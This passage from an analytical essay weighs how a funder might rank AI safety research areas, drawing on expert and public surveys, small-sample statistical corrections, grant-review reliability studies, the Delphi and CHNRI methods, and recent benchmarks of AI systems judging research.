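Surveys of ordinary AI researchers avoid hand-picking participants in this way, but the people they ask mostly don't work on safety. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the 2023 edition, the organizers wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, offered payment, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the researchers contacted, 2,778 took part.

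The organizers asked a random subset of respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. They defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI systems, beyond what making the systems more capable already achieves. Grace and colleagues report that 70% of the 1,329 people who answered wanted it to have higher priority, up from 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016.

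Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* concedes that safety researchers were probably more likely to respond, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them were safety enthusiasts who wanted more safety research, about 67% of the other respondents would still have wanted more, so this particular bias can't explain the majority.

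That majority favoured more spending overall, though, which does not show what the money should be spent on. The survey came closest to a specific research problem when it asked about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. In 2023, 54% called this problem, which is central to alignment, very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

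Two very different panels, AI researchers in 2023 and safety leaders in 2026, took the alignment problem seriously without clearly favoring extra work on it. Their answers are only loosely comparable, because the researchers compared the problem with the rest of AI and the leaders compared it with other existential risks.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. They urge work on other risks, those that clearly concern the public. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, points out that this one had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for its own, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. The low response rate is a real weakness. The finding is also compatible with the 70%, since a researcher who wants much more safety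 research may have misinformation or discrimination in mind.

Newer surveys have added little on this question so far. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A slowdown would give safety researchers more time, but funders can't infer from support for a slowdown how those researchers should use that time.

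For the foundation with $10 million, the choice of panel matters most when it decides between technical research and other kinds of work. Specialists will recommend technical projects, while the summit's leaders might recommend policy work in Washington or Beijing. Neither the leaders nor the general AI researchers compared agent oversight with alignment theory, so there is no outside check on how the specialists ranked those two. Premise 3 is therefore only partly secure. The raters knew their subjects, and only a large and uneven bias would reverse the broad contrasts in their ranking, but they were not obviously the right people to judge how technical research compares with anything else.

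### Whether the public should have a say

All of these panels leave out most of the people whom AI will affect. Peter Slattery of MIT, quoted by the University of Queensland, notes that the public and users of AI suffer most of its harms but have limited power to reduce them. Whether the public and users should help rank research depends on the kind of question the ranking is meant to answer.

Some of the questions are about facts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. One group will turn out to be closer to the truth, and a vote can't decide which. The staff see more of the technology, but they also have a stake in it and may have joined the company because they already expected rapid progress. Whether a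 monitoring tool catches a misbehaving agent is also a question of fact, and there is little reason to poll the public about it.

Other questions are about values, such as how bad it is for millions of people to lose their jobs compared with a small chance of a pandemic, or how much the interests of people not yet born should count. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't give anyone special authority on these questions.

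Experts often answer such questions without noticing. The 2025 survey's threshold for severe harm (100 deaths or $10 billion) equates one death with $100 million, while the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe (a million deaths or $100 billion) equates one death with $100,000. Neither team meant to put a price on a life, and thresholds are only rough markers. But the implied prices differ by a factor of a thousand, and no technical finding could show which is better.

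Public opinion on values is fairly easy to obtain. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Like many expert surveys, the poll let people call everything important. The answers also partly reflect beliefs about facts, since someone who expects AI to destroy few jobs has less reason to worry about protecting workers.

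Experts and the public do not always divide as expected. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), where AI researchers worked seems to have mattered more to their views on training data than their being experts. Among those in industry, 25% thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic AI researchers sided with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get creators' explicit permission.

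A funder could therefore ask experts to estimate how much of each kind of harm research in a domain would avert, and ask a representative group of citizens, or of the people most exposed, to decide how much each kind should count. Suppose $10 million for agent oversight would avert 8 units of harm from loss of control and 1 unit of harm to workers, while the same amount for research on fair hiring systems would avert 2 and 6 units respectively. If loss of control gets 80% of the weight, agent oversight scores 6.6 and fair hiring 2.8. If it gets 30%, the same estimates give agent oversight 3.1 and fair hiring 4.8.

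A government spending tax money has a stronger duty to use the public's weighting of different harms than a private foundation, whose donors may care most about one kind of harm. That weighting would help little in choosing between agent oversight and alignment theory, because both are mainly ways to keep AI under human control. It would matter much more for research on fairness, privacy and accountability, which the 2025 survey did not rank.

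## Turning individual ratings into a ranking

Premise 4 is that the experts' combined ratings give a stable order. The top ten hardly changes under a different formula (see the section on importance and usefulness), but it might change a lot with different experts, because only three or four people rated several of those ten areas.

CBRN evaluations, in second place, had three ratings for importance. An average of 4.67 from three people can only mean two 5s and a 4. If one of them had answered 3 ("neutral") instead of 5, the average would have been 4.00 and the promise score 17.33 instead of 20.22, which would have put the area 14th. The same change to one importance rating does much less to areas with more raters:

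| Sub-area | Importance raters | Published score | Score if one 5 becomes a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling patterns | 3 | 21.25 (1st) | 18.42 (6th) |
| CBRN evaluations | 3 | 20.22 (2nd) | 17.33 (14th) |
| Evaluating deception | 4 | 20.19 (3rd) | 18.06 (joint 8th) |
| Oversight of LLM agents | 9 | 19.70 (4th) | 18.77 (5th) |
| Latent capabilities | 16 | 18.59 (6th) | 18.06 (joint 8th) |

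Latent capabilities lose only half a point but still drop two places, because the scores around sixth place are so close together.

The foundation's choice between agent oversight and alignment theory is safer, but not as safe as the scores suggest. Agent oversight leads verifiable architectures, the highest-ranked alignment theory topic, by 6.6 points (19.70 to 13.06). O'Brien and colleagues published the variances for both, so we can estimate the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how much it would vary from one panel to the next. It is about 2.9 points if a rater's views on importance and tractability are unrelated, and about 4.1 if they rise and fall together. If the two areas were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. The order is therefore probably right. The lower scores for decision theory, formal verification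 and embedded agency are slightly more evidence for it, though probably much the same people rated them.

### Correcting for small samples

Shrinkage, a standard statistical correction for small samples, moves each area's average rating toward the average across all areas, and moves it further when fewer people rated the area. Chance probably has a larger effect on an extreme average from three people than on the same average from sixteen, so the best guess at how a large panel would rate the area lies between the three people's average and the overall average.

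One simple method gives an area's average rating a weight of n/(n + 3), where n is its number of raters, and gives the remaining weight to the overall average. The 76 ranked areas average about 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability.

Three people rated the importance of emergence and scaling patterns, so their average rating of 5.00 gets a weight of 3/6 and becomes 0.5 × 5.00 + 0.5 × 3.8 = 4.40. Four people rated its tractability, so their average of 4.25 gets a weight of 4/7 and becomes 3.93. Multiplying the two results gives a corrected score of 17.3.

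Agent oversight had nine raters on both questions, so its own averages get a weight of 9/12. Its importance becomes 0.75 × 4.67 + 0.25 × 3.8 = 4.45, its tractability becomes 4.04, and its score is 18.0. Latent capabilities had sixteen raters, so the weight is 16/19, the corrected averages are 4.28 and 4.13, and the score is 17.7. These two areas, previously fourth and sixth, now rank above the area that was first.

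| Sub-area | Published score | Published rank | Corrected score | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4 | 18.0 | 1 |
| Latent capabilities | 18.59 | 6 | 17.7 | 2 |
| Emergence and scaling patterns | 21.25 | 1 | 17.3 | 3 |
| Evaluating deception | 20.19 | 3 | 17.1 | 4 |
| Evaluation methodology | 17.40 | 14 | 16.7 | 6 |
| CBRN evaluations | 20.22 | 2 | 16.6 | 8 |
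| Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 5 | 16.5 | 9 |

Verifiable architectures barely move (13.1), because they were already close to average.

The 3 in the formula is only illustrative. The right number is the variance among raters of the same area divided by the true variance between areas, but the published results don't include enough variances to calculate it. Research on grant review suggests it could be much larger. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated the reliability of the average score, which is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between the proposals, at 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with twelve. Both figures fit a weight of n/(n + 12). With 12 in place of 3, latent capabilities would come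 first in the AI survey with 16.2, agent oversight second with 15.9, and emergence and scaling patterns sixth with 14.9. But 12 is probably too high here. NIH had eventually funded all 48 proposals, some after revision, so they were likely more alike than 76 research areas that range from biological weapons tests to the mathematics of training errors.

The choice of average to shrink toward is also debatable. CBRN evaluations belong to a category whose three ranked areas all scored very well. A statistician could shrink their score toward that category's average, which would leave it at about 20.0. Whether this is sensible depends on why the whole category scored so well.

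### Generous and severe raters

One possible reason is that its raters were generous. Some people give a 5 to anything useful, while others reserve it for very few items. This matters little if everybody rates every area, because each person's habits affect all the scores equally. But in the 2025 survey people rated only the categories they had chosen, so a generous group could raise the scores of its own areas without raising the others.

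No more than four people answered either question about CBRN evaluations, evaluating deception or cyber evaluations, probably the same few each time. If they rate everything half a point higher than other experts would, correcting all three areas for this would lower the score for CBRN evaluations to 15.97 and put them 18th. The raters needn't have favored their own field, since they might be just as generous about other fields. Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only make the inflated average more precise.

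Grant reviewers differ in this way. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a University of Wisconsin–Madison news story, quotes the psychologist Elizabeth Pier on a study of reviewers who scored the same applications. Each reviewer was consistent across applications, but the reviewers shared no method for converting the number of weaknesses into a score. Forscher and colleagues likewise found more consistent differences between reviewers than between proposals. They could separate the two kinds of difference because each reviewer scored three proposals and about 26 reviewers scored each proposal.

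O'Brien and colleagues may be able to do something similar with the answers they already have. The average respondent assessed about ten sub-areas, which usually means more than one category. A statistical model could use the raters who covered several categories to estimate how generous each person is. The model would need the individual answers, though, and there may be too few such raters.

A new survey could avoid much of the problem by design:

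- *Anchor items.* Everyone rates the same five or six areas as well as their own. If the evaluation group averages 4.5 on the anchors and the hardware group averages 4.0, the organizers subtract half a point from the evaluation group's other ratings. This assumes that the groups differ in generosity and don't really disagree about the anchors, so the anchors should come from several fields.
- *Paired comparisons.* Raters see two areas and choose which should get the next $10 million. A common model gives each area a strength and assumes that people prefer area A to area B with probability A/(A + B), so an area with twice the strength wins two times in three. The organizers then find the strengths that best fit all the choices.
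- *Best-worst scaling.* Raters see four or five areas at a time and pick the best and the worst. An area that appears 20 times, with 9 votes for best and 2 for worst, scores (9 − 2)/20 = 0.35.

In the last two designs, a generous rater can't give every area top marks, but the results show only how the areas compare with one another. Some area would still come first even if the whole list were a waste of money, so the survey should keep at least one question about how valuable the areas are in absolute terms.

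These designs also need people who can compare topics across fields. A list of 105 areas has 5,460 possible pairs, and most of them can be left out of a survey, but some of those included must span two fields. If theorists compare only theory topics and hardware engineers compare only hardware topics, their answers produce two separate rankings that can't be merged.

### Whether separate panels agree

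The most direct way to test premise 4 is to give the same items to two panels. Nobody seems to have done this with AI safety research areas, but researchers have done it with grant applications.

For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers and divided them into four panels. The panels reviewed applications from the same pool of 25 real cancer research proposals, under conditions close to those of an NIH meeting. In each panel, three reviewers first scored each application alone, from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, and every member gave those a final score. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

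Average agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before the discussion to 0.67 after it, but between panels it fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Discussion brought each panel's members closer to a common view, but the four panels' views had less in common than their members' initial scores.

One application shows how this can happen. Two panels reviewed it, and in both the reviewers' scores averaged 3.0 before the meeting. In one panel, the three reviewers announced final scores of 4, and the chair remarked that this was very favorable given the serious concerns they had raised. All three then changed to 5, a worse score. In the other panel, the score stayed at 3.0.

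In the group's next paper, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) looked only at the written comments and scores that 43 reviewers had produced on their own. They found no agreement about the quality of 25 applications, and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Others have since cited this result as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary.

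*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that this goes too far. NIH had funded all 25 of those applications, either at once or after revision, so they came from roughly the top 18% of what NIH receives. Reviewers who can easily tell a good proposal from a bad one may still disagree about which of two good ones is better. When Erosheva and colleagues analyzed applications of all qualities, 72 from one funder and 2,076 from NIH, the reliability was above 0.6. When they kept only the best applications, estimates of zero became quite likely. With so few reviewers per application, an estimate can also come out as zero when the true reliability is higher. The 95% interval around the 2018 result runs from 0 to 0.14.

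Their overview of earlier studies puts the zero in context. All the figures are for scores that reviewers gave before any discussion, and the averages combine two to four reviewers:

| Funder or study | Proposals | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 |
| Australian Research Council (two studies) | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 |
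| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 260 | 0.14–0.41 | 0.25–0.58 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Pier and colleagues, 2017 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Pier and colleagues, 2018 | 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Another study, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application in 81–82% of cases when it was weak, but in only 33–35% of cases when it was among the best. Expertise made no difference to this. The contrast is partly due to where the cutoff was. Two reviewers who give a weak application a 3 and a 4 both reject it, while two who give a strong one a 1 and a 2 disagree about funding it. The raw scores actually differed more for the weak applications. But funders have to set a cutoff somewhere, and it usually falls among the best applications.

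The 76 research areas in the AI survey also vary widely in rated quality, with scores from 4.67 to 21.25. If research areas behave like grant proposals, a second panel would probably also put agent oversight well above the mathematics of training errors, but it might well reorder the top fifteen, whose scores run only from 17.00 to 21.25. Premise 4 therefore holds for the difference between the top and bottom of the list, and probably for ranking agent oversight above alignment theory. It fails for the order of the highest-scoring areas, which is the part people quote.

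### What disagreement means

Experts may disagree because of noise (such as a hasty reading or a mood), because they make different assumptions about facts, or because they value different things. These causes call for different responses, and a funder can't tell from the variance in ratings which one led to the disagreement.

Verifiable architectures had the highest combined variance in the survey, 2.80. The published averages and variances are precise enough to recover nearly all the answers. On importance, seven or eight of the twelve raters strongly agreed that solving the problem would significantly reduce severe harm, three or four disagreed or strongly disagreed, and nobody was neutral. On tractability, five strongly agreed, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed.

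Noise alone is unlikely to explain this split, because careless answers tend to scatter around a middle rating, and none of the importance ratings fall in the middle. Differences in the raters' values don't explain it very well either, since the statement specified the harm in deaths and dollars. They would more naturally explain a split over, say, pluralistic value alignment.

It seems likelier that raters made different assumptions. The importance statement assumed a working solution, but a rater who chose "strongly disagree" for AI with provable safety may think that a proof covers only a simplified model of the world, and that the dangerous failures will happen where the model is wrong. On tractability, raters may disagree about whether anyone can write down a good enough model. They may also have had different halves of the area in mind, as discussed in the section on research domains.

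An organizer can find out why experts disagree without much effort. If the same people give different answers a month later, much of the disagreement is noise. The organizer can also bring out assumptions by asking for reasons, or by repeating the question with one assumption fixed, such as "suppose we had an accurate model of the system's surroundings". If the two groups then give similar answers, the funder knows they disagreed about that assumption. If they still disagree after accepting the same facts, they probably have different values, and the funder has to decide based on its own.

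Averaging works well when ratings differ because of noise, but poorly when experts are split like this. The published method also averages importance and tractability separately before multiplying them, which ignores whether the same people rated both highly. If the people who rated importance highest also rated tractability highest, multiplying each person's two ratings and then averaging the products would give verifiable architectures 15.33, over two points more than the published 13.06.

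Some disagreement is useful. Nobody has a complete overview of a field, as *Registered report protocol* points out, so we should expect reviewers with different expertise to notice different things. But it is hard to predict who will disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, examining factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity. Most of the effects were small. For example, reviewers of the same gender disagreed only a little less. A survey organizer therefore can't get rid of disagreement just by choosing raters with the right background, and is better off asking them why they disagree.

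### Letting experts revise: the Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts revise their answers anonymously, which should prevent the kind of influence the grant panel's chair had by speaking up. But the experts still see the group's answers, and some may move toward the majority without having learned anything. As with the grant panels, agreement at the end doesn't show that the group has found something out. To check whether it has, the organizer should run two groups separately and compare their final lists.

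Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a Delphi to set priorities in a neighboring field, research on how to forecast AI. They invited 32 experts, and 15 took part. The experts first wrote down, at any length, which questions and methods researchers should prioritize. The organizers merged duplicates, grouped the rest by theme and sent the list back for comments. Twelve of the experts then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

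The most important question was how best to check forecasts of AI progress against what happens (4.62), followed by how to make forecasts useful to decision makers (4.54). Among methods, the experts preferred combining statistics with human judgment (4.52) to pooling expert opinion (3.34).

Having the experts write the list deals with one weakness of the 2025 survey, whose respondents could suggest new areas but not rate each other's suggestions. Every item was on the list because at least one expert had called it a priority, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn readers not to treat low-scoring items as unimportant.

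It did nothing about small samples. Many experts skipped items, for reasons the organizers could not determine, and most methods received only five to eight ratings. "Statistical forecasting techniques" had two. The standard deviation shows that its average feasibility of 3 came from one rating of 1 and one of 5, not from two lukewarm ratings. The experts also scored the list only once, so this Delphi doesn't show whether seeing other people's ratings would have brought them closer together.

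### Weighting experts by test questions

The ratings so far have all counted equally. Roger Cooke's "Classical Model", from the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, the experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions from their own field, for which the true values are available. They typically give a best guess and a range for each quantity.

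The test produces two scores, which Hanea and Nane call calibration and information in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Calibration measures whether an expert's ranges contain the true value as often as they should. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about nine of them should contain the true value. Information rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't do well overall by always giving very wide ones. The two scores together determine how much weight each expert's answers get.

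There is good reason to test experts. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by their test performance also seems to help. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that the weighted combination beat an equally weighted one in all but one of those studies. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favors weighting. A real test would compare predictions with the answers to the questions of interest, which researchers rarely learn.

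Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) separate two sources of improvement. Starting from a plain average of the experts' best guesses, predictions improved by 29% when the organizers combined the experts' full ranges of uncertainty with equal weights, and by 58% when they also weighted the experts by performance. A survey could therefore get half of the benefit without testing anyone, just by asking for ranges. (Cooke invented the method, so an independent comparison would be welcome.)

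The 2025 survey couldn't have used any of this, because an answer of "agree" can't turn out to be right or wrong. A survey could use it by asking for quantities, such as the share of attacks a given monitor will catch, and including test questions, such as how a particular model scored on an evaluation whose result the raters haven't seen. But a rater could know every current result and still have poor judgment about which research will succeed. Tiny panels are another obstacle, because if the test questions eliminate two of three raters, the ranking depends on one person.

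### How health researchers set priorities

The method most similar to the AI survey comes from global health. A panel of 15 experts developed the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method in twelve meetings between 2005 and 2007, with World Bank funding. Others have since used it in more than 100 studies. *Research priorities to address the global burden of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* lists the World Health Organization, the governments of China, India and South Africa, and the Gates Foundation among the method's users.

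The organizers begin by defining the context. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* lists five parts: the health problem, the people who should benefit, when results should arrive, the style of investment (cautious or risk-seeking) and the returns funders expect. Experts then propose research ideas, and experts score each idea against criteria set in advance, such as whether researchers could answer the question and whether the answer would reach the people who need it. For *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, the organizers wrote to 348 experts, and 74 of them sent in 406 suggestions.

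*Setting health systems research priorities for Afghanistan* describes how a recent exercise turned the scores into a list. A working group decided how much each criterion should count, and the organizers then calculated a priority score for every idea and a measure of how far the experts agreed on it. Funders can see both figures together in the list. The AI survey reports variances in an appendix, and for only 15 of the 76 areas.

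Specifying the funding context more fully would have helped raters assess verifiable architectures. O'Brien and colleagues specified a budget and two years of funding, but not when the benefits had to arrive or how much risk the funder would accept. A rater thinking of a cautious government agency and one thinking of a foundation that favors risky projects could have agreed on all the facts and still given opposite answers.

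More than 100 studies show that health funders find CHNRI practical, but not that the ideas at the top of the lists led to better results than those at the bottom. CHNRI also doesn't guarantee a large panel. The Afghan exercise took 22 months from identifying the experts to analyzing their answers, which is too slow for AI safety. A version for AI safety would have to keep the written context and the published agreement scores, and finish in a few weeks.

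## Whether experts can tell in advance which research will pay off

Premise 5 is that funding the domains experts rank highest will produce more than funding the ones they rank lowest. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI safety research. The closest evidence comes from medical grants, because committees have scored them for decades and anyone can look up what the funded researchers published.

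### The record of grant panels

NIH, the US medical research agency, gives each grant application a percentile score, with 0 the best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 two economists matched the scores of 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers each grant produced in its first five years and the citations those papers had collected by 2013. They compared grants only with others that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, grants, experience and institution. After these adjustments, a score ten points worse came with about 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. The reviewers had evidently learned something from the proposals that wasn't on the applicants' CVs.

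The scores were even better at predicting great successes. The same ten-point difference meant 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. This is a little surprising, since people often accuse funding agencies of avoiding risky ideas. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that agencies typically average their reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer. Both findings can be true, because the data cover only funded grants and so leave out novel proposals rejected for low average scores.

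Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, took the same data and kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Two earlier studies, each of a single NIH institute, had found no correlation between scores and productivity.

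The two analyses mostly address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. In Fang and colleagues' figures, a grant scored one percentile point worse gets about 10 fewer citations on average, so one scored ten points worse gets nearly 100 fewer, in a group where the median is 128. (Some of that gap may have nothing to do with reviewers, because newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations.) But citations vary so much between grants, with a standard deviation of around 600, that the scores are little help in predicting how any one grant will do. An agency that makes thousands of grants therefore gains a good deal by following the scores, while a foundation that makes one would hardly notice the difference.

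Citations are also a poor measure of what a safety funder wants. A team that finds out how much a model can help someone build a biological weapon might show the result to one government and never publish it.

### The missing comparison

Both analyses cover only applications that NIH funded. To know whether the committees chose well, we would also need to know what the rejected projects would have achieved with the same money, which almost nobody can observe. Following the rejected applicants doesn't solve the problem, because they may publish less for lack of a grant.

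About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, which would normally have meant rejection, but NIH staff funded them as exceptions. Among these grants, those with worse scores tended to receive *more* citations. The staff had presumably seen something that the committees had missed or weighed differently. But they had picked these projects out of thousands, so we can't infer how an ordinary rejected project would have done.

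With a ranking of research domains the problem is worse, because funders who follow the ranking help to make it come true. Suppose a panel puts domain A first and domain B last, and funders give A $10 million and B $1 million. Two years later, A has produced 20 useful results and B has produced 3. The panel looks right, yet each million bought 2 results in A and 3 in B. (B might also have run out of good ideas at $2 million, and the record wouldn't show that either.)

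### From judging a project to judging a domain

NIH reviewers read plans of up to 25 pages and could check the applicants' earlier work. The specialists in the 2025 survey had to imagine both the projects and the people who would carry them out, so the modest success of grant committees may not carry over to them.

The more serious gap is that the 2015 analysis compared grants only within a committee. It shows that reviewers of heart research could tell better heart projects from worse ones, but not whether anyone could have predicted if heart research would pay off better than cancer research. A foundation choosing between agent oversight and alignment theory has to make that second kind of prediction.

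Domains should in one way be easier to judge than single projects, because luck accounts for much of a single project's success or failure and averages out over many projects. If the projects in a domain succeed or fail independently, the average of 50 of them varies only about a seventh as much as a single project does. But the projects in a domain also share risks, and those don't average out. For example, if new models learn to recognize when someone is testing them, every project that relies on tests suffers at once, and a panel that failed to foresee this would be wrong about the whole domain. I don't think anyone knows which effect is larger.

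### Forecasting the results of experiments

Social scientists have done more to test foresight directly. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers describe a study before its results are known, other people forecast the results, and the organizers later compare the forecasts with the results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. The projects had drawn 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of them.

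Forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. Academics did slightly better than other people. Expertise in the field of the study did not improve accuracy, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were *less* accurate. Some individuals forecast consistently well from one study to the next, so accuracy is partly a stable skill. (The two economists also practiced what they preached. In *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, a ten-minute survey on the same platform, they invited people to forecast the findings of this very study.)

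If AI safety researchers resemble these forecasters, averaging their opinions is sensible, and the 2025 survey gained less foresight than one would hope by letting people rate the categories they knew best. The tendency to overestimate matters less, as long as it is about equally strong in every domain.

The comparison is limited because rating a domain involves more guesswork than forecasting the result of an experiment whose question and method are already known. The rater has to guess which experiments people will think of, whether those will work, and whether companies will use the results.

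### People and AI systems as judges of AI research

Since 2025, several groups have measured how well AI systems judge research, often comparing them with human experts. These studies are useful even to a funder who would never let a model choose a grant, because the researchers had to define good judgment in order to test the models. The post *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste (choosing a good problem) and tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting them). Most of the firm evidence is about tactical taste.

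One simple test is to show someone two research ideas and ask which will score better on a benchmark. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) collected 1,585 such pairs from conference papers and recruited 25 experts. On pairs about language processing, a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task and given a search tool was right 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a wide margin. Off-the-shelf models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models on the same kind of question, using results from public leaderboards. Past results appear to contain patterns that help predict new ones, and experienced people do not seem to pick up all of them.

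*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a harder skill, choosing which experiments to run. It used eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model and human, carried it out and reported the results. This repeated until the run had used 40 hours on one high-end chip or 120 hours had passed. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits, at least two to a task, and only the best human attempt on each task counted.

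A model's multiplier is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months.

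AI systems now choose experiments at least as well as good researchers do when someone has already chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, and several of their results suggest that this may be a different skill from choosing experiments.

First, every task came with a score that the researcher could check within minutes, whereas a person choosing between agent oversight and alignment theory gets no score for years, if ever. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that withheld the scoring rule, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but one would expect it.

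They also classified 540 final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and most of the stronger ones combined known techniques. The human experts' final submissions contained no inventions either, so this result doesn't show that models lack imagination. Forty hours on one chip probably doesn't give anyone much chance to invent. A new research domain usually begins with an idea nobody has had before, so this kind of test can't show who would recognize such an idea.

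In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments, each from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The newest models closed about half of the gap between a naive guess (that the next score would equal the last one) and the best accuracy that random variation allows. That is real foresight, but the experiments were small, with fast and precise scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn gave no comparable figure for people.

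The models appear less capable outside computing. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) built 20 tasks from the records of real biology laboratories. In each task, an agent sees what the laboratory knew at some point and has to commit to the next step. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. But the criteria came from what the laboratory actually decided, so a model would lose marks for proposing a better experiment.

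### When the yardstick is human opinion

This difficulty gets worse as the judgment becomes more strategic. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, which is close to what a funder does. Almost all the models performed close to chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, while another researcher would have agreed on an estimated 77%.

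Nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% shows only that researchers agree with one another, not that human experts have a foresight that machines lack. The figure also leaves out the harder cases. When experienced safety researchers first scored the proposals, they agreed on just 53% of pairs of proposals, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had talked in pairs and the organizers had kept only strongly held preferences, and to 77% when the organizers also dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores. Some of the early disagreement was trivial (one person had misread the text), and some was about whether a technique would work. A model wrote all the proposals, often in answer to the same question, so they may have been unusually hard to tell apart.

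Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same problem in political science. They had 19 models propose studies of American politics and compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. Graders who did not know which was which judged GPT-4's study designs better than Snyder's only 9% of the time, but preferred the designs of nearly every leading model released since January 2026 to his. They still mostly favored Snyder's papers on whether the question was worth asking. The human graders, who were doctoral candidates in the subject, showed no consistent agreement about which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful concept in a field like theirs.

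AI safety isn't quite in that position, since in principle a research question is good if answering it prevents harm. But prevented harm is hard to observe, and unless it can be observed, a test of strategic judgment can only compare one opinion with another. So evidence that machines choose problems less well than experts isn't evidence that the experts choose well.

### Whether AI systems will bend the agenda

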